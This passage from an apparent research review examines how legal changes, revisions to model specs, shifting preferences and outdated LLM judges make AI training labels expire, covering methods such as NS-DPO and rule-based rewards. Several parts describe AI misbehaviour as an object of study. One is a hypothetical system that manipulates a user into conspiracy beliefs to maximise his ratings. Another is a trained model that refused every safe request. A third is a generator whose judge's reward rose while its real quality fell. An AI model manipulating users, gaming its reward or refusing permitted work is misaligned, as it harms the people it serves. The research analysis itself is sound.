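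Huang and colleagues tested nine models on samples of 100 cases of each kind, repeated four times. Every model scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code applied and below 0.25 when earlier law did. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the widest gaps, scoring 0.82 and 0.01. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors came from applying the new Code to a case under earlier law. The opposite mistake never made up more than 14%.

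The models had some knowledge of the earlier laws but often didn't consider which law applied unless prompted. Shown the text of a provision, they could tell whether it came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time. They correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about which law applies when. A short reminder to think about the timing of events and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on earlier-law cases from 0.14 to 0.47.

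The gap is smaller for newer models, but it remains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 0.41 and Claude Opus 5.5 up to 0.32 on the earlier-law cases, while both scored around 0.7 on the cases under the Code.

The German and Chinese results are compatible. A model can't apply an amendment it has never seen, so it falls back on the older rule. Once its training data contains plenty of text about the new law, it tends to use that law even for earlier events. Vietnam's recent provincial reform may fall between these two stages, since models that had learned of it still often gave the old province.

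The second tendency matters for anyone who builds a verifier from current statutes. On a question about past events, that verifier would reward the mistake the Chinese study found most often and reject an answer that correctly applied the earlier law.

Filtering statutes by date works well when the question makes the relevant date clear. Cymbler and colleagues report similar success with French tax law. On 209 questions, eleven models scored an average of 3% from their own knowledge and 98% with a search system that selected the right version of the law. The 3% is not representative, however, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed.

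The relevant date is not always obvious, and the rule that new laws do not apply to earlier events has exceptions. Under China's transitional rules, the Civil Code can govern earlier events if it fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights. If two parties signed a contract before 2021 but carried it out afterwards, the Code governs a dispute about the later performance. Huang and colleagues point out that a search agent such as LegalSearch-R1, which looks up the law for a given date, does not determine which date applies.

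An LLM judge might share the trained model's preference for one version of the law. Cymbler and colleagues therefore graded their French questions with fixed rules that look for the article number and the exact rate, and they criticise the German study for relying on a judge. But the German study's judge had a reference answer for every question, which limits this risk. Its grades also correlated strongly (0.85) with a legal expert's on 192 responses.

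## Do preference labels expire when norms, tastes and written rules change?

Unlike a statute, a preference label usually has no start date. It records only that someone chose one response over another. It can still go out of date if the developer revises the written rules that annotators follow, if people's views change, or if the developer hires different annotators, whose labels differ from the earlier ones even if nobody has changed their mind. The evidence is strongest for rule revisions, the only one of these changes with a clear date.

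### When the developer rewrites the rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators at OpenAI used rules to score responses to sensitive requests on a scale from 1 to 7. If the model was supposed to refuse outright, a short apology and a statement that it couldn't help earned a 7. A wordy or judgmental refusal scored lower, and a response with forbidden content got a 1. The researchers then converted the scores into preference labels.

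On 12 September 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision changed the refusal style to "safe completion", which should make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. This probably reverses some older judgments. Under the 2024 rules, a refusal that went on to offer other useful information could not count as ideal, because an outright refusal had to contain nothing else. Under the new style, that response may be the better one. (Mu and colleagues used simplified example rules, not OpenAI's real ones, so the comparison shows how a label can flip but not how many did.)

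OpenAI has revised the document three more times since then:

| Date | Change to the Model Spec | Possible effect on older labels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | "Safe completion" replaces the earlier refusal style; new principles for agents | Bare refusals may no longer deserve the top score |
| 27 October 2025 | Self-harm guidance now covers signs of delusion and mania; a new section discourages emotional reliance on the model | The preferred response may be one that went along with a delusion |
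| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | The same response can be right for an adult and wrong for a teenager |
| 18 August 2026 | New guidance on false premises; OpenAI removes outdated guidance written for models that did not reason | Labels that enforced the removed guidance no longer have a rule behind them |

Most of these changes add or clarify guidance rather than reverse it. An addition can leave every old label correct and still create a gap, because no label covers the new situation. To recheck an old label against the December revision, a developer would need to know the user's age, which a pair of responses doesn't reveal.

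Even these dates are less precise than a statute's, because annotators may not have received new instructions on the day a revision was published. OpenAI keeps the versions in a public repository, so anyone can compare the wording. But as with amended laws, a change in wording may not change a verdict.

Anthropic has revised its equivalent document less often. It published the first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and a new one on 21 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the new version directly in training, including to rank responses, which is why it matters for preference labels.

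Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on principles and less on fixed rules, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. A principle may need revising less often than a detailed rule, but when it does change, it is harder to tell which old labels are affected. The constitution also notes that it does not fully fit some of Anthropic's specialised models, so a label can be right for one model and wrong for another at the same time.

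### Changing the rule without relabelling

Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid relabelling old data each time the rules changed. Their solution keeps the rules out of the preference labels and applies them during reinforcement learning. A language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user. The probability of a "yes" to question $i$ is $\phi_i(x, y)$, and the total reward is

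$$R_{\text{total}}(x, y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x, y)$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model. (The sum also includes a few scores that combine several answers.) A program chooses the weights $w_i$ so that responses the rules rank higher receive a higher total. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so this takes minutes on a laptop. If the rules change, the developer edits the questions or the ranking and fits the weights again. To adopt safe completion, for example, the developer could stop penalising refusals that offer something more.

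One set of runs shows how outdated labels can affect a model's refusals. The researchers trained a medium-sized model on safety data based on earlier rules, with and without the rule-based reward. They then measured how often its refusals had the style the current rules called for.

| Source of the safety reward | Refusals in the current ideal style |
|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 0.0% |
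| Outdated labels | 0.0% |
| Outdated labels and rule-based reward | 75.2% |
| Rule-based reward | 76.7% |
| Current labels | 93.8% |

On this measure, the outdated labels were no better than no safety labels. Leaving them in did little harm once the rule-based reward was present, since the difference between 75.2% and 76.7% is within the margin of error. But the paper gives neither the age of the old labels nor the differences between the two sets of rules, so some of the gap between 0% and 93.8% may come from the quantity or quality of the old data.

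The outdated labels also made the model refuse too many safe requests. Adding the rule-based reward cut these refusals by ten percentage points, according to the paper's text. But the column headings in its appendix do not fit several of the runs, so the ten points may instead be a gain in safety.

With fresh human labels, a larger model gave no unsafe responses in a human evaluation but answered only 84.7% of safe requests. With the rule-based reward, 97.3% of the model's responses were free of unsafe content, and it answered 97.0% of safe requests.

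A model can also fail to learn the rule from fresh labels. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on new human labels refused every safe request in their test. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data included a refusal as an example of a bad response, so the reward model never learned to penalise refusals. The researchers had to add refusals by hand and train again.

The rule-based method depends on a capable grader. The largest model answered 94% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but the smallest answered only 44%. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the questions, and new questions would need a similar check. The method suits behaviour that someone can state as a rule, such as apologising in a refusal. It is less suited to judging whether an essay is good, so developers still rely on preference labels for matters of taste.

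### How much do people's own answers change?

There is little evidence on changing views. No published study appears to have asked people to relabel the same toxic comments, or the same chatbot responses, several years apart. The closest study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed people for up to two weeks.

Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including number of child dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, in varying order so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

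On average, participants departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. These figures include changes of mind within a single session, so they partly measure noise.

Changed labels are weak evidence of changed norms, because people often answer the same question inconsistently. If someone departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will disagree 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8$). A developer who relabelled hard cases after five years and found that 30% had flipped might therefore be seeing no change in views. To detect a real change, a study would have to repeat some questions within a few days and others after several years, then compare how often the answers changed.

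Some of the instability was systematic. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and the models' predictions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). The 196 people with the steadiest answers also tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them or because they were tired.

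Unstable preferences were harder to learn. The researchers trained one model per person and tested it on answers it had not seen. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, the least stable group's error rate also rose as people answered more questions after the model was trained. So preference labels can lose some predictive value within days, at least for hypothetical moral dilemmas posed to people who are not doctors.

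### When the annotators change

A change of annotators can look like a change of views. Suppose that 80% of one group prefers a short answer to a long one, and 40% of another group does. If three quarters of the annotators come from the first group, 70% of the labels favour the short answer. If the developer later hires three quarters of its annotators from the second group, the figure drops to 50%. Anyone who looks only at the dates of the labels will see a drop of 20 points, even though nobody has changed their mind.

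More labels from the same pool of annotators won't solve this. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports an earlier result that a single reward fitted to people who disagree converges on the Borda ranking as labels are added. This ranking orders responses by how often they win against the others, so it depends on who the annotators are.

Annotators also bring local assumptions to their work. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. A different pool of annotators might have rejected those responses under the same rules and on the same date.

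### Why drift looks like noise

Most training on preferences uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the first response has a reward 1 higher than the second, people should choose it about 73% of the time. The model treats the other 27% as noise.

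This formula has no date in it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the reward also depends on time, $r(x, y, t)$. Suppose the first response's reward was 1 higher than the second's for 80 months, then opinion reversed and the second's was 1 higher for 20 months. With equal numbers of labels each month, the first response wins 73% of the early comparisons and 27% of the recent ones, or 64% overall. Fitting the undated formula to all these labels gives a mild preference for the first response and treats the disagreement as noise, even though people now prefer the second by a clear margin.

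### Giving old labels less weight

Son and colleagues' remedy, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), reduces the influence of each label according to its age. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response as better rewarded if the trained model has become more likely to produce it than a fixed reference model is. For pair $i$, with preferred response $y_i$ and rejected response $y_i'$, the difference in reward is

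$$h_i = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i' \mid x_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, and $\tau$ controls how closely training keeps the two together. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of $-\log \sigma(h_i)$ over all pairs. NS-DPO multiplies each term by a weight that shrinks with age:

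$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - 1 - t_i} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

The present is step $T$, the label dates from step $t_i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the most recent step, $T - 1$, have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, every further step back reduces the weight by 5%:

| Steps older than the newest labels | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 13.5 | 0.50 |
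| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 99 | 0.006 |

If a label's weight is multiplied by 0.95 at each step, it halves in $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95 \approx 13.5$ steps. That is a little over a year if a step is a month, or about three months if a step is a week. A dataset spread evenly over 100 steps has a total weight of only about 20 steps' worth of new labels.

In the example with 80 old months and 20 recent ones, discounting raises the recent labels' share of the weight from 20% to 65%. The weighted win rate of the first response falls from 64% to 43%, so the model now favours the correct response. The true win rate is 27%, so the model still underestimates the change.

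Son and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the expected reward that the trained model loses compared with the best model for present preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

$$\text{regret} \lesssim d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward, and $B$ limits how far preferences moved over the whole period. For a fixed $B$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Methods that assume fixed preferences need only four times as many, but their guarantee fails if preferences move.

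The proof covers a simplified class of models and assumes that the developer knows $B$, which determines the best value of $\gamma$. It also assumes a similar number of labels at each step, so more labels mean a longer period. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets worse. The guarantee is therefore most useful when preferences change by a limited amount and then settle.

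### What the experiments tested

Son and colleagues simulated every change of preferences in their experiments. They assigned labels to 100 artificial time steps and changed the source of the labels partway through. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and measured how often it ranked a held-out pair the way the final source did. Guessing would score 50%.

| Simulated change | Source of the labels | Result |
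|---|---|---|
| Opinions on global issues move gradually from one country's to another's | Survey answers from the US, then from Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO around 55% |
| Preferences switch suddenly | One reward model, then another | NS-DPO ahead by up to about 20 points |
| Helpfulness gradually gives way to safety | Two scores from the same reward model | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points |

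The first experiment resembles a change of annotators more than a change of views, since no German or American changed their mind. The third resembles a revision of written rules. None of the experiments used labels that people had given years apart.

The simulated changes were also extreme. In the second experiment, Son and colleagues varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed from 50% to 100%. At 70% or less, ordinary DPO did about as well as NS-DPO. Changing tastes seem unlikely to reverse more than 70% of the preferences in a real dataset, so a developer with milder drift might gain little from discounting.

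In the tests on helpfulness and safety, the researchers also calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change. For a sudden change at step 81 of 100, their formula gives about 0.76, a half-life of two and a half steps. A developer who doesn't know when preferences changed couldn't choose $\gamma$ this way. The other two experiments used 0.95 throughout.

To test whether a model could learn to account for dates on its own, the researchers added the time step to each prompt and trained with ordinary DPO, but this brought no meaningful improvement. In a small synthetic problem, they tried discarding all labels older than a cutoff. With the best cutoff, this eventually matched NS-DPO, but it took more training and was more sensitive to the choice of cutoff.

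Later work has mostly cited the method without testing it further. *Controllable AI* (November 2026) presents it as the remedy for a reward that becomes outdated, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) mentions it among the improvements to DPO. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also adds time-dependent weights to preference training, but they depend on the turn in a conversation, not the calendar date. No one seems to have tested the method on real labels collected over several years.

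### Age is a poor guide to expiry

Discounting treats all labels of the same age alike. A five-year-old preference for working code over broken code is still valid, but it loses as much weight as a five-year-old judgment about offensive language. Son and colleagues found that NS-DPO matched DPO when preferences had not changed, which suggests that this loss can be harmless. But they had spread the labels in that test randomly over all 100 steps, so most topics probably had some recent labels. Real datasets are less evenly spread. If a company collected 1,000 labels on a rare hazard in a single batch 50 steps ago, they now count as much as about 77 new ones, even if the right response to that hazard has never changed.

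Sudden changes cause the opposite problem, because expired labels keep too much weight. Suppose a developer reverses a rule after many steps of labelling and continues to collect labels at the same rate. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 steps in total, the new labels gain influence as follows:

| Steps since the reversal | Share of labels that follow the new rule | Their share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
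| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 14 | 14% | 52% |
| 20 | 20% | 65% |
| 50 | 50% | 93% |

For the first 13 steps, the old rule still outweighs the new one. A smaller $\gamma$ would shorten this period but discard more labels that are still sound. When the date of a change is known, as it is for a written rule, a developer can do better by relabelling or removing only the labels it affects. Discounting makes more sense for gradual changes in taste, which have no date and no list of affected labels.

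Discounting older labels also assumes that newer answers are better. Keswani and colleagues note that reweighting may suit genuine changes of mind, but that random changes call for methods that tolerate noise. If their participants used fewer features in later sessions because they were tired, discounting would give the answers they gave when tired more weight than their earlier, more careful ones.

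### Do newer preferences deserve to replace older ones?

The correct answer to a factual question, such as India's population, is the current one, but with preferences someone has to decide whose judgment counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant must either break the promise she asked for or override what she wants now.

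One argument for newer preferences is that people may reject an earlier view because they have more experience or better information, and a model trained on the earlier view would hold them back. Carroll and colleagues call this problem reward lock-in and give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user approved of unhealthy thought patterns at the time, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even though he would later have questioned them.

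The counterargument is that an AI system may have caused the change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, and the system receives a reward of −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates any further exposure at +100. A system that maximises his rating at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob's newest preferences lead him to approve of the result, and labels collected from him afterwards would reflect that approval.

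This is a particular problem for discounting older labels. If people's tastes shift because they use a chatbot, and its developer gives most weight to their latest labels, each new version will reinforce the shift the last one caused. Regular retraining won't prevent this, because Bob will keep saying he wants conspiracy theories. Labels from before he used the system may be the only record of what he wanted without its influence.

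Going back to those labels does not fully solve the problem either. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected them, a system that followed them would draw him back to his theories whenever he began to doubt them. Following old labels can also make people unhappy by giving them what they once wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

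Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which of a person's preferences count, including those at the start, at the end and at each moment. Every one either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as well off as without the system. In Bob's case, this means the system can do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system has exact information about what each version of a person wants, so real cases should be harder.

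Son and colleagues designed their method to give priority to present preferences. They acknowledge that a model trained this way stays fixed after release, so future users will have a model that reflects past preferences.

The developer has the authority to decide which version of a written rule applies in training, so whether a label has expired can be checked against the latest version, though this doesn't show whether the new rule is better. When people's views change, a date and a choice don't show whether they changed their minds after careful thought or because of fatigue or manipulation. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

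## Can a model used as a judge check whether an answer is current?

An LLM judge can usually check whether an answer is current if it has an up-to-date reference answer or a complete list of changes. Without either, it relies on what it learned before its training cutoff, so a judge with training data up to 2022 may reject "India" as the answer to "Which country has the most people?" The outdated answer is in the judge's weights, where nobody can look it up and correct it as they could in an answer key.

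A model can apply outdated knowledge without any sign of doubt. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL needed intervention. The EU had made that level its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge appears to end. The model applied older, less protective US thresholds and didn't mention that they might be out of date. As a judge, it might mark down a response that used the new limit.

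### One model can have several cutoffs

A single cutoff date may not describe what a judge knows, so a developer may not be able to avoid this problem by using the judge only on facts from before its cutoff. LLMLagBench asks models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, or about seven per week. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly.

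| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Drops found | Average score in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, then 0.93, then 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, then 0.88, then 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, then 0.19 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's main training data ended in early 2023 and that a later stage of training added a smaller selection of newer text. A judge trained this way might have learned one fact from 2024 but not another. However, the model declined to answer 29% of questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third, so some of the drop in its performance may reflect caution.

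Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4 answered November 2023, although its scores stayed high until late 2024. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021.

A judge may also fail to use a newer fact that it has learned. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open-weight models and found that, in some cases, each could produce the newer fact when the prompt mentioned a date but otherwise preferred the older one. Models that had learned of Vietnam's provincial reform behaved the same way.

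### Do judges reject newer facts?

No published study appears to have measured how often judges without a reference answer reject facts from after their cutoff. The closest evidence comes from fact-checking, in which a model decides whether a claim is true, and it is inconclusive. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o did worse on reported events than on established facts, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 49% on events and 58% on facts. But events and established facts differ in more than their age. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its cutoff (80%) than on claims from before it (73%).

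Even that result doesn't show that the model knew newer facts, because a newly published claim can be about an old fact. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could check many newly published claims using information from before their cutoffs. Comparing claims by publication date therefore mixes new facts with old ones.

Overall accuracy can also hide how often a judge rejects new facts. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that gave Llama 3.3 70B retrieved evidence. The system was 91% accurate on 196 claims published after the model's release, about the same as on older claims. But 182 of those claims were false, so calling every claim false would have scored 93%. The system recognised six of the eight true claims, but eight is too few to estimate how often it rejects new facts.

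Giving the judge a reference answer should remove the problem, because the judge then only has to compare two answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges do this. They replaced correct reference answers with different ones and wrote a response to match each version. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the response that matches the reference it is given.

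Many judges did not grade by the new reference answer when it replaced the original. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of replacement. The largest losses came from rejecting responses that matched the new reference. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's existing knowledge, so that knowledge was the likely cause.

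Correcting an answer key may therefore not be enough. If a developer changes "China" to "India", an older judge might still reject "India". But the experiment probably overstates this risk, because its replacement answers were false and some were absurd. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's score fell by 8 to 22 points. Questions about fast-changing facts also caused less trouble than questions about permanent ones, perhaps because judges favor a particular answer to them less strongly.

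GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the bias may grow in stronger models, but its evidence is how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in another task. Lee and colleagues tested grading directly, so their result is better evidence about judges. On Natural Questions, a version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost 7 points, compared with 29 for the ordinary version.

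Judges did well in other studies where they were given the current answer. In *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests models on events after their cutoffs, a judge with written criteria agreed with a human on 794 of 800 responses. Prior and colleagues gave their judge reference answers and found that it agreed with a legal expert most closely on amendments made after the tested models' training.

### A test with 48 replaced internet standards

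Developers often can't supply a current answer to every question, but they may have a list of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested how judges use such a list, using RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. The official index records when one RFC replaces another, so the researchers didn't have to label anything themselves.

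They chose 48 replacements and wrote four answers for each:

| Answer | Correct? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the old RFC for a date after its replacement | No | Whether the judge catches an outdated citation |
| Cites the new RFC for the same date | Yes | Whether the judge accepts the current document |
| Cites the old RFC for a date before its replacement | Yes | Whether the judge compares dates or objects to anything old |
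| Cites a different old RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced | Yes | Whether the judge objects whenever a newer document exists |

One question asks which document specifies "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" as of 1 October 2026. The outdated answer is RFC 6312, from July 2011. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title.

The researchers gave the judge both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but removed any sentence that announced the replacement. In most conditions they also included a line from the replacement record giving the cited document's status. An outdated citation counted as caught only if the judge's response gave replacement as the reason, rather than a vague complaint about the content.

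With the full record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each caught all 48 outdated citations, and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple program that looks up the record would also have caught all 48, so we can infer little from this result about the judges' own ability.

Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so for these 24 it described the old document as "in force". They also tried three other ways of presenting the same incomplete record. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

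| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer outdated citations when given the incomplete record than when given no record, although the two texts were the same in both cases. The judges passed nearly all the missed answers without comment.

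The result held when the researchers removed a second random set of 24 replacements. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The two sets shared 12 replacements, so the evidence covers 36 in total.

### Why an incomplete record can be worse than none

If the record has no entry for a document's replacement, the document looks as if it is still in force. A judge that relies on the record stops checking the texts for signs of replacement, so it produces false positives by accepting outdated citations it would otherwise have caught.

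How complete must a record be before it helps? Let $c$ be the share of replacements it contains, $t$ the share of outdated citations the judge catches from the texts alone, and $g$ the share it catches where the record has a gap. If the judge catches every replacement that the record lists, it will catch more with the record than without it when

$$c + (1 - c)\,g > t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{t - g}{1 - g}.$$

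From the texts alone, Gemini caught 43 of the 48 outdated citations, so $t$ is 0.90. It caught 1 of 24 at the gaps, so $g$ is 0.04, and the record would have to be about 89% complete. The same calculation gives about 93% for GPT-5.5, 65% for Gemma and 63% for Claude. These thresholds assume that the missing replacements are typical. In practice, a record is more likely to lack recent changes, or changes that nobody announced, such as the implicit repeals in EU law.

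The calculation also doesn't count the record's main benefit, fewer false alarms. Given only the texts, each judge wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the full record, Claude flagged 4 and the other three judges flagged none.

The wording "no replacement recorded" is true even when the record has a gap, but it didn't restore any judge's performance. A warning that the record omitted some replacements worked much better for three of the four judges. Claude's recovery could be due to chance, because it had lost only eight catches.

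The false alarms also returned. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of the 48 updated documents, Gemini flagged 6 and Claude flagged 7, about as many as with no record. The record was correct about all of these documents, so the judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two against each other. Gemma raised only one false alarm, but it also recovered few of the catches it had lost.

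Shah and colleagues can't say why the judges followed the record. The judges may have done so because nothing indicated that it could be wrong, and the effect of the warning supports this. The reply format also gave them no way to report a contradiction, which might be why they didn't. When the researchers added that option in a later run, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations at the gaps, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

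The texts could also mislead the judges. Every updated document that a judge wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements when the titles matched but only 2 of 15 when they differed. Judges may therefore do worse on contracts and regulations, where an amendment can look very different from the original. Some false alarms are debatable, because an update can introduce a new version of a protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer.

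An earlier pilot shows why a test needs correct answers as well as outdated ones. Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents for dates when they were still in force. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to five. The four judges in the main experiment rarely flagged correct answers.

### When the trained model changes and the judge does not

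A judge can also become unreliable when the facts stay the same but the model it grades changes. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* tested this with Scale-RAE, a model that can generate images and assess whether an image matches a prompt. The researchers froze a copy of the assessing part and used its scores as the reward.

At the start of training, this judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with those of a panel of three other models that predict which images people prefer. As training changed the generator, the correlation fell to 0.18. The judge's scores rose during training, but the generator's score on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points.

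The judge stayed equally accurate on old material throughout training, giving the better of two images the higher score in 81% of 300 fixed pairs. Regrading old responses can therefore help identify the cause of a failure. Some of the judge's old verdicts will now be wrong if a fact has changed. If only the trained model has changed, those verdicts will still be right, and the errors will appear in the model's new responses.

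The researchers then updated the judge after every 2,000 training steps on the generator's latest images, using the judge's own labels. Its agreement with the panel recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first update but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again each time training resumed. This is probably because the new labels repeated the judge's errors.

Training worked better with outside information. With a frozen judge alone, the final GenEval score was 44.9, below the model's score of 49.5 before training. When the panel scored one image in 16, the final score was 54.4. The same should apply to changed facts, since a judge that labels answers from its own knowledge can't supply a fact it never learned. But an outside panel would help only if its knowledge were more recent than the judge's.

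The experiment concerned images, so text judges may decline at a different rate. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that text judges trained on responses from stronger, newer models graded weaker, older responses about as well as judges trained on the older responses did. Developers who retrain a judge on newer responses may therefore lose little accuracy on older ones.

### Judges that a provider controls

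Freezing a judge requires a copy of its weights. Many developers instead use a model hosted by another company, which decides which version runs and for how long. If the company changes the model, verdicts can change even though the developer's prompt and reference answers are the same. If it withdraws the model, as could happen to the judge in OSWorld 2.0, nobody outside the company can regrade old responses with the same judge.

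Users can have little control over a judge model's settings. Shah and colleagues used Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude through a Kaggle service that sets the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, without reporting it. They had reused some replies from their pilot, which used a different request format. When they sent those prompts again in the new format, 12 of Claude's 1,152 scores changed, along with 8 of Gemini's and 7 of GPT-5.5's. No scores changed for Gemma, an open-weight model they ran at temperature 0.

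These differences did not affect the study's conclusions, and they don't show that a provider altered a model. An accidental repeat of 72 prompts to Gemini produced 30 different replies but changed only one catch. To detect an altered model, a developer would need to regrade a fixed set of responses regularly and check whether more verdicts changed than in ordinary repeats.

Replacing a withdrawn judge can change scores much more. Given the same texts and incomplete record, Gemini caught one of the 24 outdated citations and GPT-5.5 caught nine. A developer who switched between them would see the measured error rate change even if the graded answers were identical. Grading one set of responses with both judges before the old one is withdrawn would show how much of the change in scores comes from the switch.

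A model trained on a judge's grades can also carry some of the judge's errors over to new questions, as Yue and Vance found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026).

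## What does training on expired labels do to a model?

GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so an expired label can teach a model an outdated answer only if the model already gives that answer some of the time. Suppose a model answers the population question eight times, saying "India" six times and "China" twice. A key that still lists "China" gives each "China" an advantage of about +1.73 and each "India" about −0.58, the same as in the earlier 16-attempt example because the proportions are the same. An up-to-date key reverses the signs.

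If all eight attempts answer "India", the expired key gives them all a 0, and the model learns nothing from equal scores under GRPO. The only harm is the computing time wasted on the eight attempts.

The table shows how the effect of the expired key changes as old answers become more common. The last column is the number of "China" answers multiplied by the advantage of each.

| "China" answers out of 8 | Advantage of each "China" | Advantage of each "India" | Total push towards "China" |
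|---|---|---|---|
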